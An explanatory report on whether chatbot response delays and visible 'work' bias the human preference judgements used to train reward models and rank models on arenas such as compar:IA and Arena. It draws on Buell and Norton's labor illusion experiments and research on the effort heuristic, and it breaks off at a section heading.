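# The labor illusion in human preference labelling: whether response delays inflate the data used to train AI models

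## How human judgements become training data, and what counts as a delay

The labor illusion is people's tendency to value a service more when they see signs of work while they wait, even if the result is identical. Ryan Buell and Michael Norton named the effect in 2011, after experiments with simulated travel and dating websites. People also wait for chatbots. Some answers begin almost at once and others after most of a minute, and nearly all appear a few words at a time.

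This matters beyond product design because AI companies collect people's judgements of answers in large numbers and use them to train new models and compare existing ones. If a person rates an answer higher because they waited for it, the higher rating could end up in the data as credit for the text, and a model trained on that data might learn something nobody intended.

### From a prompt to a trained model

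A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After its first round of training, on huge amounts of text, it can continue a passage but can't reliably do what a user asks. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one way to train it to follow requests more reliably. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method OpenAI used to turn its GPT-3 model into InstructGPT. Later versions of RLHF build on this method.

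Ouyang and colleagues first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers that people had written, then collected judgements of the model's own answers. In the simplest case, the model writes two answers to the same prompt and a rater picks the better one, which is called a pairwise comparison. The rater may be a paid worker, a visitor to a public comparison site or an ordinary user asked for an opinion while using the product. The recorded judgements make up the preference data. Ouyang and colleagues used about 40 contractors and 33,000 prompts for this step. To save time, they had contractors rank between four and nine answers at once, and a ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which suggests that many choices were close. When two answers are close, something other than the wording might affect which one a rater picks.

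Some interfaces also ask how much better the chosen answer is. Lambert (2025) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers have often reduced even an eight-point scale to a record of which answer won.

The developer now has a pile of choices and wants a number for any answer, including answers no rater has looked at. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each answer has a score $r$, and that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

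$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. The higher-scoring answer's chance rises to about 62% with a gap of 0.5, 73% with a gap of 1 and 88% with a gap of 2. The gap equals the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. For example, 0.622 divided by 0.378 is 1.65, and the natural logarithm of 1.65 is 0.5. Adding ten points to every answer's score leaves the predicted chances unchanged because only the gap affects them.

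A reward model is a model that learns to produce these scores. Developers usually start from a language model and replace its last layer, so that it outputs a single number where it used to output words. For a prompt $x$, with a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

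Suppose the reward model scores answer A half a point above answer B. The loss is 0.47 if the rater chose A and 0.97 if the rater chose B. Training shifts the scores toward the rater's choice, and the shift is larger when the loss is larger. Over many pairs, the scores settle where they best match how often raters chose each kind of answer. If raters pick one kind over another 62% of the time, the best-fitting gap is 0.5, whatever their reasons.

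The reward model that Ouyang and colleagues trained took a prompt and a response as input, which is the standard arrangement. The input contains no timestamp or other record of whether the rater waited 20 seconds for the answer or saw it immediately. So if the wait swayed the rater, the model is still trained as if the choice depended only on the text.

The last step uses no raters. The language model answers fresh prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, because the reward model's scores become unreliable for text unlike anything the raters judged. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to skip the separate reward model and train the language model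 directly on the pairs, with a loss still based on the Bradley–Terry formula.

RLHF is less central than it was when ChatGPT was new. Lambert describes it as one stage among several, mostly concerned with style and with preferences that are hard to quantify, while rewards for mathematics and code can come from automatic checks. Language models also now make many of the comparisons that people used to make. A language model judging two finished texts doesn't wait for either to be written, so delays matter only for the human share of the data. Outsiders don't know how large that share is at the leading laboratories, though Lambert reports that these laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

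People's choices are also used to rank finished models. On an arena, a public site for comparing models, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they asked for a choice between two answers because it is hard to get many strangers to share one grading scale. They fit the same Bradley–Terry formula to the votes, but score each model instead of each answer. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) observe in *Worth the Wait?* that people generally read such votes as judgements of each model's text.

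### The parts of response time

People can experience a slow answer in several different ways. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems* (Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues, 2025) divides a request into three stages, which are waiting for a turn on the server, processing the prompt, and generating the answer.

Queueing is the wait for a turn, and its length depends largely on how many other people are using the service. This makes it useful to researchers, because a busy server delays an answer for reasons unrelated to the answer's quality. Queueing and prompt processing together make up the time to first token, which is the wait between sending a prompt and getting the first piece of output (*FairBatching*, 2025). Longer prompts increase this wait more than proportionally. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of a 32,000-token prompt, which needs four times the computation of one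 half as long.

Reasoning models write out long workings before they start on the answer, which some products show and others hide. When the workings are hidden, the user never sees the first token, so the time to first token can be short even if the user waits a long time for something to read. *Reasoning Language Model Inference Serving Unveiled* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures the time to the first *visible* token. Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* has a similar measure, the time to first answer token, which includes the time spent reasoning. Whether the workings are visible matters for the labor illusion, because visible workings are a sign of work and a blank screen isn't. Li and colleagues also found that a reasoning model's running time rises with the difficulty of the problem, while an ordinary model's hardly does. A slow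 answer from a reasoning model is thus often an answer to a hard question, so any comparison of slow and fast answers has to account for difficulty.

Once the answer starts, most chatbots stream it, showing it piece by piece as the model generates it. The reader then has to wait only if the text appears more slowly than they read. Agrawal and colleagues put typical reading speed at about six tokens a second.

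Total time runs from sending the prompt to the arrival of the last token. In a 2025 conference talk summarised by the organiser, AI Engineer, a speaker from Artificial Analysis compared how long two OpenAI models took to produce 500-token answers. GPT-4.1 took a median of 4.7 seconds, and o4-mini, set to reason at length, took over 40 seconds. A person reading six tokens a second would need about 83 seconds to read either answer. Even o4-mini therefore finished long before most readers would, so the main difference for a user was the wait before the answer began to appear.

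Answers with the same total time can also differ in how that time breaks down. An answer that starts after 20 seconds and streams for five takes as long as one that starts after one second and streams for 24, but raters may not react to them in the same way. Studies differ in which part they measure or manipulate. Tan and Yin (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, set the time to first token at 2, 9 or 20 seconds. Chen and colleagues used logs from compar:IA, an arena run by the French government, where the recorded duration runs from the server's request to the model provider until the last piece of the answer comes back. It excludes the trip from the server to the visitor's browser. A result about one of these quantities may not hold for the other. The broadest term is delivery, which covers everything about how and when an answer appears on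 screen, but not its words.

Another delay is the time the rater takes to choose. Psychologists call this "response time", and some research on preference data has adopted both the term and the measurement, based on the idea that a quick choice tends to reveal a strong preference. In the drift-diffusion model, the standard account in psychology, noisy evidence for one option over the other builds up until it reaches one of two thresholds. The threshold it reaches determines the choice, and the time it takes to get there determines the response time. The more the options differ in value, the faster the evidence builds up on average. Both *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) and *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) build on models of this family, and both point out that ignoring response times leaves the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

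Decision times are noisy in practice, because some raters are habitually quick and some tasks take longer to read. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses only the order of the times within a group of similar comparisons, such as those by a single rater. On simulated data, it matched a standard Bradley–Terry model while using 61–83% as many comparisons.

The labor illusion concerns the model's response time, not the rater's decision time. But if the rater's timer starts when the prompt is sent, or while text is still streaming, the recorded decision time will include some of the model's delay. A method that treats slow decisions as a sign of weak preference will then underestimate the strength of the rater's preference.

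### Three meanings of "inflate"

Lambert remarks that since reasoning models arrived, users may think a model is less intelligent if it replies too fast, and adds that researchers have done little work on how small interface changes affect raters. Even if users do judge models this way, it doesn't follow that delays inflate preference data, because "inflate" could mean at least three things.

One possible effect is that people who wait longer rate every answer higher, for example giving four out of five instead of three and a half. To detect this, a researcher would need to randomly assign people to different waits and have them rate answers on an absolute scale. Pairwise comparisons can't show it because, as Chen and colleagues point out, a delay that slows both answers cannot change which one wins. A bonus added to both scores also cancels out in the Bradley–Terry formula, which uses only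 the difference between them. A rise in all ratings could therefore be large, and matter to whoever designs the waiting screen, without affecting a reward model trained on pairs. However, developers sometimes build pairs from ratings by setting a prompt's highest-rated answer against a lower-rated one. The bonus then cancels only if all the answers to the prompt came with the same delay.

Delays could also inflate one answer's standing relative to the other in a pair. If the two answers arrive differently, the slower one, or the one that visibly unfolds, may win more often than its text alone would justify. The effect could also favour the faster answer. Evidence for either effect has to come from pairs whose delivery differs while the wording stays the same, or from pairs where the delay is randomly assigned to one answer. A higher win rate for slow answers is not enough, because long answers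 take longer to write, hard questions draw long answers, and reasoning models are both slow and strong. Absolute ratings don't settle the question either, because someone who rates generously after a wait may not favour the slower answer when comparing two side by side.

The third meaning concerns the trained model, which might learn to produce text with features that accompany delay. It can't learn that slowness itself is rewarded, since the reward model never receives the delay as an input. But if raters favour slow answers and those answers also tend to be long, the reward model might learn to reward length, and the language model would then write longer answers. If the delay were unrelated to anything in the text, the reward model would have no such feature to reward. Establishing which of these happens requires an experiment on models, because votes alone can't show it. For instance,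 researchers could train one reward model on choices that contain the delay effect and another on choices that don't, then compare what they reward.

Whether an effect of the second kind counts as an error depends on what the numbers are for. Chen and colleagues argue that delivery is a confound if a leaderboard is meant to measure the quality of text, but belongs in the score if the leaderboard is meant to measure the service a user gets. The effect is more clearly an error when the numbers are used to train a reward model, because a reward model scores text in order to train a model that outputs text, and that model can change its own speed only by changing how much it writes.

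For training data, the open questions are whether a delay, or the way the text appears, changes which answer a rater picks when the wording is the same, and if so, how much of that change carries over to the trained model.

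## The labor illusion: what Buell and Norton's experiments showed

In *The Labor Illusion*, Buell and Norton (2011) kept search results the same but varied how long people waited for them and what they saw while waiting. Studying preference data calls for the same kind of comparison, although their experiments used websites rather than chatbots, and the results were mostly lists of flights.

Buell and Norton were interested in self-service. A customer at a bank counter can watch the teller count the money, while a cash machine counts it out of sight. They suspected that customers value a service less when its work is hidden, even if it is faster. They thought websites could fix this with operational transparency, which means showing customers the work a service is doing, or appears to be doing, for them. Earlier research gave them some reason to expect this to work. Yeung and Soman had argued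 in 2007 that people who find a service hard to evaluate may judge it by how long it took, and Morales had found in 2005 that customers feel they should repay a firm for extra effort, even if the effort doesn't improve quality.

### Waiting with and without a display

In Experiment 1, 266 people used a rebranded copy of a popular travel website. Everyone searched for the same trip and got the same itineraries at the same prices. Buell and Norton randomly assigned some people to get the results instantly and the rest to wait 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 or 60 seconds. Some of those who waited saw only a progress bar. The others saw the same bar plus a changing list of the sites being searched and an animation of fares coming in. The search was simulated, so the display showed no real work. Buell and Norton scaled the animation to the length of the wait, so everyone who saw it was shown the same number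 of sites and fares.

Participants then answered four questions on seven-point scales: whether this was a high-quality service, whether they would want to use it, what they would be willing to pay for it, and whether other people would approve of it. The average of the four answers is the "perceived value" in the results below. All four questions are about the service rather than the flights. A rater comparing two chatbot answers judges the answers themselves, so an effect on perceived value may not carry over in full.

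Perceived value averaged 5.36 with the work on display and 4.96 with the bar alone, a difference of a little under half a standard deviation. It was higher with the display at all six waiting times. Ratings generally fell as the wait got longer, and Buell and Norton found no sign that the display's advantage depended on the length of the wait. They write that ratings with the display "compared favorably" with ratings of instant results, but report no statistical test of that comparison.

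### Choosing between a slow site and an instant one

Experiment 2 is the closest of the five to a pairwise comparison. In a laboratory, 118 people ran the same search on two rival travel sites with different branding and got identical results from both. One site answered instantly, while the other took 30 or 60 seconds and showed either the display or only the progress bar. Buell and Norton randomised which site came first and which brand was slow, then asked each person which service they would choose.

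| Slow site's wait | Chose the slow site, work shown | Chose the slow site, progress bar only |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 62% | 42% |
| 60 seconds | 63% | 23% |

In Buell and Norton's regression, showing the work raised the log-odds of choosing the slow site by 1.30. An increase of that size would raise an option's chance of being chosen from 50% to about 79%, which would be a very large effect in votes on chatbot answers.

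The percentages come from small groups, of about 30 people each if the four conditions were equal in size. There is fairly strong evidence that the display made people more willing to choose the slow site, but weaker evidence that people prefer a slow site with a display to an instant one. Across both waiting times, roughly 37 of 59 people would have chosen the slow site with the display. If people were indifferent, a split at least that uneven would still occur a little over 5% of the time.

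Participants might also have chosen the slow site because watching it go through a long list of airlines suggested that it searched more widely than its rival and would find better fares next time. In that case, they would have been responding to evidence, although the evidence was false, and the effect would have little to do with effort itself. Buell and Norton tested this explanation in their next experiment.

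### What an unexplained wait does

In Experiment 3, 143 people used the travel site in one of five conditions. One group got instant results. A second group first saw a list of 100 sites that the travel site said it was preparing to search, and then got instant results. The other three groups waited 30 seconds. One saw only a progress bar, one saw the list and then a progress bar, and one saw the full display from Experiment 1.

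| Condition | Perceived value | Perceived effort | Gratitude | Sites people thought it had searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant | 4.76 | 5.07 | 4.90 | 19 |
| List, then instant | 4.97 | 5.13 | 5.09 | 25 |
| 30 seconds, bar only | 3.82 | 4.59 | 3.44 | 21 |
| List, then 30 seconds with bar | 4.49 | 4.75 | 4.43 | 53 |
| 30 seconds, work shown | 5.13 | 5.50 | 5.19 | 28 |

The list convinced people that the site had searched widely, at least when a wait followed it. Those people guessed on average that it had searched 53 sites, nearly twice the guess of people who saw the display, but they valued the service less. Believing that a site has searched more sites therefore doesn't explain the display's advantage. Reduced uncertainty doesn't seem to explain it either, since people who saw the display reported feeling about as uncertain and uneasy during the wait as people who saw only the bar.

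The instant group matters most for the question of delays because it shows how people valued the service when they didn't have to wait. The group that saw only a progress bar rated the service 0.94 points lower than the instant group, and the display group rated it 0.37 points higher. The two waiting groups therefore differed by 1.31 points. Nearly three-quarters of that difference is the drop from an unexplained wait, which the display prevented, and only the remainder is a gain over having no wait.

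Even that gain is uncertain. Buell and Norton don't report a test of it, and a rough calculation from their published averages and standard deviations gives a p-value of around 0.12, so it could be due to chance. The evidence for the drop from the unexplained wait is much stronger, with a p-value well below 0.01, although the degrees of freedom in their tests imply that the bar-only group had 18 people.

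The display of work raised perceived value, but the wait by itself lowered it, so the labor illusion does not mean that people value things more because they waited for them. If two chatbot answers took different amounts of time and neither showed any sign of work, these results suggest raters would favour the faster one. The slower answer would gain only if something on the screen looked like work, as gradually appearing text or a reasoning model's visible workings might.

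### Effort, gratitude and value

Buell and Norton argue that visible work makes people think the service has tried hard for them, and that they value the service more because they feel grateful for this effort. They call this gratitude "reciprocity" and measured it by how positive, grateful and appreciative people felt toward the company.

In Experiment 4, Buell and Norton tested whether the amount of work matters. All 116 participants waited 30 seconds. For some, the site searched 3 sites and returned 15 results; for others, it searched 36 sites and returned 433, but the best result was the same for everyone. People who saw the display rated value at 4.89 on average, compared with 4.46 for those who didn't, and were also more satisfied and more inclined to use the service again. The number of sites had no detectable effect on value, although people noticed the difference, guessing about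 13 sites in the high-work conditions and 7 in the low-work ones.

This doesn't quite show that the amount of work is irrelevant. The display added 0.69 points when the site searched 36 sites and 0.21 points when it searched three, though the smaller effect could not be distinguished from zero. The experiment was too small to tell whether the difference between the two effects is real. Buell and Norton conclude only that people may be fairly insensitive to the amount of work unless something draws their attention to it.

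Buell and Norton tested the proposed chain with a path analysis. This method fits a regression for each link and estimates how many standard deviations the later variable changes when the earlier one increases by one standard deviation, with the other variables held constant.

| Link | Experiment 3 | Experiment 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Visible work → perceived effort | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Perceived effort → gratitude | 0.58 | 0.80 |
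| Gratitude → perceived value | 0.68 | 0.52 |

All six coefficients are statistically significant. Multiplying the coefficients along the chain gives the display's indirect effect through effort and gratitude, which is about 0.09 in Experiment 3 and 0.08 in Experiment 4.

The analysis would have counted against the theory if the display hadn't raised perceived effort, or if people who perceived more effort hadn't felt more grateful. But it can't establish that perceived effort causes gratitude or that gratitude makes people value the service more, because Buell and Norton randomised only the display. The evidence for those two steps is correlations between people's answers to different questions.

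Those correlations could easily have another source. In Experiment 3, participants rated the value of the service before answering the questions about effort and gratitude, so someone who liked the site for any reason might then have rated its effort highly too. The questions also overlap, since the effort scale includes the website's expertise and thoroughness, which are close to judgements of quality, and the gratitude scale includes how positive people feel toward the company.

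Buell and Norton's claim of "full" mediation in Experiment 3, meaning that the display affects value only through effort and gratitude, is too strong for the data. The three links outside the chain had coefficients between 0.06 and 0.09, none of them significant. But the coefficients along the chain multiply to only 0.09, so a direct effect too small for the study to detect could be about as large. In Experiment 4, one of the links outside the chain was significant, at 0.32. To fit the size of the other effects, it would have to be the direct link from perceived effort to value.

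A better test would change the middle steps directly. For instance, researchers could show everyone the same display and tell half of them that it was a stock animation. If the display works through perceived effort, it should lose most of its effect on the people who were told. Buell and Norton expect something similar. They warn companies that inventing labor comes close to an ethical boundary, and that customers who suspect manipulation may stop giving credit for effort.

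### When visible work makes things worse

For Experiment 5, Buell and Norton built a fake dating site called "Perfect Match". The 280 participants picked the characteristics they cared about, and the site told them it had found 127 possible matches nearby. Some participants then watched a counter run through the 127 candidates while the site listed each characteristic they had asked for, and others saw a progress bar. They waited 15 or 30 seconds, while the remaining participants got their match instantly.

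Everyone received the same profile with a compatibility score of 96.4%, but the photograph varied. Buell and Norton chose attractive, average and unattractive photographs based on a separate group's ratings. The table gives the perceived value of the site for the attractive and unattractive photographs. Results for the average photographs were in the same direction as those for the attractive ones, but none of their comparisons with instant service was significant.

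| Delivery | Attractive photo | Unattractive photo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant | 3.34 | 3.24 | 0.10 |
| 15 seconds, bar only | 3.05 | 3.23 | −0.18 |
| 15 seconds, work shown | 4.06 | 2.47 | 1.59 |
| 30 seconds, bar only | 3.11 | 2.58 | 0.53 |
| 30 seconds, work shown | 3.42 | 2.10 | 1.32 |

When the match was unattractive, people who had watched the site work for 15 seconds gave it much lower ratings than people who got the same match instantly, and the gap was larger after 30 seconds. Buell and Norton compare this to an attentive waiter who brings terrible food. When the match was attractive, 15 seconds of visible work produced the highest rating in the experiment, but its advantage over instant service was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). A 15-second wait with no visible work made no detectable difference with either photograph, so an unexplained wait seems to lower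 ratings only when it lasts longer than that.

The last column is the most relevant to preference data. The photograph barely affected what people thought of the site when the match came instantly, but it mattered a great deal when they had watched the site work. Visible work seems to have amplified the difference between a good result and a bad one, though it had no significant effect on average across all the photographs.

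Unlike a general rise in ratings, amplification wouldn't cancel out in a pairwise comparison. It would widen the gap between the two answers, so the better one would win more often. Whether amplification happens with chatbot answers is still a guess. Judging by the degrees of freedom, each waiting condition had only about 14 people on average, and an unattractive photograph is a much more obvious disappointment than a slightly worse paragraph.

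Buell and Norton report that the benefit of the display began to decline after 30 seconds on the travel site and after 15 on the dating site. They suggest that people expect travel sites to be slower because those sites have to query other companies' databases and are usually slow. Chatbot users will have their own expectations, so neither figure is a good guide to how long they will happily watch a model work.

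### Judging quality by effort

Gratitude doesn't easily explain a rater's behaviour. A traveller might feel grateful to a site that seems to have searched hard for a cheap flight, but a contractor comparing two answers to somebody else's question has no obvious reason to feel grateful to either model. Apparent effort can also make something seem more valuable without gratitude, and this simpler effect could influence anyone who has to judge quality.

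In 2004, Justin Kruger and colleagues gave the name "effort heuristic" to people's tendency to judge a product's quality by the effort they believe went into it. In their first experiment, people read a poem and were told that the poet had spent either 4 or 18 hours on it. Those told 18 hours rated the poem higher and thought it was worth more money. In the second, people judged two paintings by the same artist. Half were told that the first had taken 4 hours and the second 26, and the other half were told the reverse. People, including those who considered themselves experts, tended to give a higher rating to whichever painting had supposedly taken longer. A third experiment, using a suit of armour, found that effort had more influence when quality was hard to judge.

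Judging quality by effort is often reasonable. *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks*, a review of psychological research on art, points out that paintings and books that take a long time are usually better, other things being equal, but that the heuristic fails in cases such as a sudden inspiration. The armour result suggests that the heuristic would affect preference data most when two answers are close in quality.

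The heuristic's replication record is patchy. In *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited*, Ziano, Yeung and colleagues (2023) repeated the first two experiments with participants from MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They replicated the painting result but not the poem result. They then revised the poem experiment and ran it on Prolific, another recruitment site, with mixed results. *The effort heuristic*, an entry in the replication atlas of the open-science group FORRT, lists no other attempts.

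Each person in the poem experiment was told about one poem and how much effort it took, while each person in the painting experiment was given two paintings that had supposedly taken very different amounts of effort. This might matter because four hours may not mean much to people until they can compare it with 26. If that is why the painting result replicated, pairwise comparisons would be unusually susceptible to the effort heuristic, because they put a slow answer next to a fast one. But poems and paintings differ in other ways too, and one successful replication is only limited evidence.

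People can also draw the opposite conclusion from the same effort. In *Of great art and untalented artists*, Cho and Schwarz (2008) ran two experiments in which they either gave people a theory, that good art takes effort or that good art takes talent, or reversed the order of people's judgements. They found that people's conclusions about effort were highly malleable. Someone thinking about talent can take long hours as a sign that the artist struggled. In *The effort heuristic in little-c evaluations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues report an "effort-derogation effect" for everyday creative work, such as the drawings people make in psychological tests.

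Raters may likewise interpret a chatbot's delay differently. One may take a 20-second pause as a sign of careful work, and another as a sign that a weak model has trouble with an easy question. The two reactions need not be equally common, and their strength may change as people get used to faster or slower models.

People's beliefs about what caused the wait also matter. Kremer and Debo showed this in 2016 with a laboratory game. *Replication Report for "Inferring Quality from Wait Time"* (Davis, Flicker and colleagues, 2023) describes a repeat of the game at two universities. Students played in groups of four and decided one at a time whether to buy a product that was equally likely to be worth $3.50 or nothing. Each week of waiting cost them $1, and the wait grew with the number of players who had already bought. In some groups nobody knew the product's quality in advance, while in others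 each player had a 50% chance of knowing it.

When nobody had inside knowledge, 94–95% of players facing a short wait bought the product. When some players did, only 80% of the uninformed players facing a short wait bought it at one university and 68% at the other, since a short queue might mean that better-informed people had turned the product down. Longer waits generally put buyers off, but when the queue might include informed players, this effect was only about a quarter as large at one university and about four-fifths as large at the other.

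Players in this game took a long wait as a good sign only because they had reason to link it to quality. A chatbot user looking at a blank screen usually can't tell whether the model is working through a difficult problem or the server is busy. *Worth waiting for*, a marketing study, suggests that waits can increase satisfaction when quality is important and either unknown or ambiguous. Many questions people ask chatbots meet those conditions, so the penalty for an unexplained wait in Buell and Norton's experiments may not hold everywhere.

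### How well the finding has held up

Buell and Norton's experiments appear to have no published direct replication. FORRT's *Management Science* page lists eight studies from the journal that other researchers have tried to replicate or reproduce, and the labor illusion isn't among them.

The journal's own replication project, described in *A Replication Study of Operations Management Experiments in Management Science* (2023), did not include the labor illusion either. Researchers in the field voted on which papers to repeat, two for each of five topics. The two on queueing were Kremer and Debo's paper and a study of how the layout of a queue affects the speed of the people serving it. *Replication Report for "Humans Are Not Machines"* (Long, Tong and colleagues, 2023) covers the repeat of the second study. Of the ten papers, six replicated at both of the sites that tried them, two at only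 one site, and two at neither, according to an announcement from the journal's editor (INFORMS's *Management Science*, 2023). A reasonable starting estimate is that a prominent experiment of this type that nobody has repeated is more likely than not to hold up, with a substantial chance that it won't.

Some features of the original work should raise that estimate a little. The display's basic advantage over a bare progress bar appeared in four separate samples, and in Experiments 1 to 3 it was too large to be easily explained by chance. But the same two researchers ran every experiment, and all four samples used much the same simulated travel site. The more specific results, including the reversal for poor outcomes, come from one experiment each.

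Some independent evidence supports the idea that a bare wait is harmful. *Maybe Waiting is Bad*, an exact replication of a 2006 website design experiment by Galletta and colleagues, confirmed that delay affects how well people can use a site and what they think of it. It didn't confirm the original paper's main finding, which was about how delay combines with other features of a site.

The nearest thing to a follow-up on the benefit of showing work comes from restaurants and cafeterias. In *Creating Reciprocal Value Through Operational Transparency*, Buell, Kim and Tsay (2014) ran two field and two laboratory experiments in which they let customers see the staff preparing food and let the staff see the customers. Customers' ratings of quality rose by 22.2%. But the staff also became 19.2% faster and reported feeling more appreciated and more willing to make an effort, so some of the higher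 rating may reflect better service. In the laboratory experiments, which are closer to the original claim, customers who could watch the process thought the staff were working harder, appreciated them more and valued the service more. Hwang, Lee and Legendre (2024), in *Operational Transparency as a Service Design*, also studied whether transparency works through gratitude and perceived value, again with human staff. People may well find it easier to be grateful to a cook than to a progress screen, so these studies leave open how much of the effect remains when software does the work.

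## Where a delay can reach the person rating

A delay can influence a rating only if the rater experiences it. Some raters judge answers that were finished long before, while others watch two models write side by side. The effect of delays on preference data therefore depends partly on whether raters see the answers arrive, and on whether the two answers in a pair can have different delays. Researchers also need a record of the timing to check later whether slow answers were rated unusually well or badly.

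### Answers written in advance

The contractors who judged answers for InstructGPT did not wait for a model to write them, because the text of each answer was complete before it was shown. Ouyang and colleagues published screenshots of the tool the contractors used. A contractor first saw the instruction next to a single answer, scored the answer from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about problems such as violent content or harmful advice. After scoring every answer, the contractor ranked them all on one page and was encouraged to mark answers of similar quality as ties. Any delay in loading a page came from the website or the contractor's connection and was unrelated to how long the model had taken to write.

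The screenshots include a clock labelled "Total time", but it is beside the page counter and probably timed the contractor. The judgements that Ouyang and colleagues list as collected don't include the model's response time. This does no harm here, because the contractors had no response time to react to.

*OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) describes a similar arrangement, except that people wrote the assistant's replies. Other users then ranked the replies by dragging them into order. They couldn't tell how long a writer had spent on each reply.

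Raters can still guess at effort from the text itself, especially from its length. OpenAssistant put a progress bar under the writing box to encourage longer messages. But length, unlike a delay, is present in the text that a reward model receives.

These are old pipelines. They also have a practical limitation, which is that a rater can't hold a conversation with answers that already exist.

### Live conversations with a choice at each turn

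In the live version, the rater types a message, receives two answers, picks one and continues the conversation. Anthropic collected its 2022 helpfulness and harmlessness data this way, and Meta did the same for Llama 2. Some waiting is unavoidable because neither answer can be generated until the rater sends the message.

The interface determines whether the rater can see a difference in timing between the two answers. If it holds the first answer back until the second is complete, the rater waits for the slower one but doesn't find out which it was. If it shows each answer as it arrives, the rater can see which came first. The answers can arrive at different times even when the same model writes both, because the longer one usually takes more time. The rater's choice also normally decides which answer the conversation continues from, so a delay that sways an early choice can change the rest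 of the conversation.

The waits in the older data were probably short. Chiang and colleagues found that the average answer is 79 tokens long in Anthropic's data and 269 in the votes that Chatbot Arena had collected by January 2024. At 20 tokens a second, answers of those lengths would take about four seconds and more than 13 seconds to write. Reasoning models can add much longer waits. A live interface that caused no problems in 2022 could therefore expose raters to large differences in timing if a company used it with today's models.

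### Public arenas

The French government's compar:IA has the best-documented display rules of the public arenas, because its source code is public and Chen and colleagues read it. It shows both answers together once both models have begun to answer. Each answer then grows as its text arrives, with a loading indicator until the model finishes. If a model reasons first, its reasoning appears in a panel above the answer.

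Starting both answers together hides much of the difference in time to first token. If the model on the left begins after one second and the model on the right after 15, the visitor waits 15 seconds for both. After that, one answer may still finish while the other is only halfway through. A model that began early might also have several paragraphs ready when the display opens, and these could appear all at once beside an answer that appears gradually. Differences in total time are often large. In Chen and colleagues' main sample of newly written answers, the middle half took from 9 to 39 seconds.

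The reasoning panel creates another difference, because it appears on only one side of the screen when a reasoning model is compared with an ordinary one. The panel may act like Buell and Norton's display of work. A visitor who votes for the reasoning model may be responding to apparent effort or may have found the reasoning convincing.

The site's designers, Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), describe the display slightly differently in *compar:IA*, writing that answers are "displayed simultaneously once generated". Read literally, this would mean that visitors see two complete answers and can't tell which was slower. Chen and colleagues' account is more likely to be accurate for the period they studied, since it comes from the code. The designers rebuilt the site's software as it grew, so visitors who voted in different periods may have seen different displays.

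Termignon and colleagues suggest that people may see faster answers as more fluent or reliable, and may mark down slower ones whatever they contain, but they report no test of this. Their suggestion fits the penalty that Buell and Norton found for a wait with only a progress bar, but not the benefit they found when people could watch the work. Termignon and colleagues also warn that some visitors may vote without reading both answers carefully. Those visitors have to rely on something else, such as length or formatting, and they can easily notice which answer arrived first.

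Researchers can study delays on the site only because it has recorded the total time for each answer since February 2025. The total doesn't show how much of that time was a wait for the first word. From March 2026, the site sometimes showed a replay instead of a newly written answer, and the public data mark which answers were replays.

Visitors to compar:IA can also give one answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, even while the other model is still writing. The site's leaderboard uses these reactions as well as the votes. It can therefore include a reaction that a visitor gave to the first finished answer before seeing all of the second.

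Any such effects could influence model training as well as rankings. Termignon and colleagues surveyed people who had requested the data, and about a third of the 25 who replied said they used it to train models. The licence forbids training on answers from proprietary models and some open ones.

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is better known, but its timing is less well documented. In 2024, Chiang and colleagues described how people compare responses and vote in its interface, but not when the text appears. Arena's *FAQ* covers the ranking formula and the anonymity rules, but not timing.

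Arena has, however, tested a way for visitors to avoid a wait. In a trial called Fast Mode, which Arena (2026) described in February, a visitor may see a "Get fast response" button while both answers are loading. Pressing it swaps in faster models. The button appears only when Arena has suitable models available, and it disappears once text starts to stream.

Fast Mode could change the rankings even if no visitor considered speed when voting, because it changes who judges the slow models. Suppose half of all visitors are patient and half are impatient, and a slow model wins 60% of votes from the patient ones and 40% from the impatient ones, perhaps because patient people ask harder questions. If everyone votes, the model wins 50%. If half of the impatient visitors swap it out, 75 of every 100 visitors remain and the model wins 40 of their votes, or 53%. Its share rises because some of the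 people least likely to vote for it have left. If impatient visitors liked its answers more than patient visitors did, its share would fall.

The swaps could also change which models visitors compare. The button appears only before text starts to stream, so visitors probably have the most time to press it when both models are slow to start. That would make comparisons between two slow reasoning models rarer.

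A rating system can correct for uneven numbers of votes. Chiang and colleagues deliberately showed some pairs of models more often than others, then weighted each vote by one divided by the probability that their system would choose that pair. A vote on a pair with a 2% chance of being chosen therefore counts twice as much as a vote on a pair with a 4% chance. This correction requires knowing the probabilities, which under Fast Mode depend partly on how patient visitors are. Arena could estimate them from its records of who pressed the button, but reweighting pairs would not recover the opinions of the people who left.

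Arena announced the trial without explaining how it treats votes cast after a swap. Its general rule, given in its FAQ, is that a vote counts towards the rankings if the visitor casts it while the models are anonymous. Swapping one anonymous model for another doesn't break that rule, so these votes may well count.

### Comparisons and thumbs inside products

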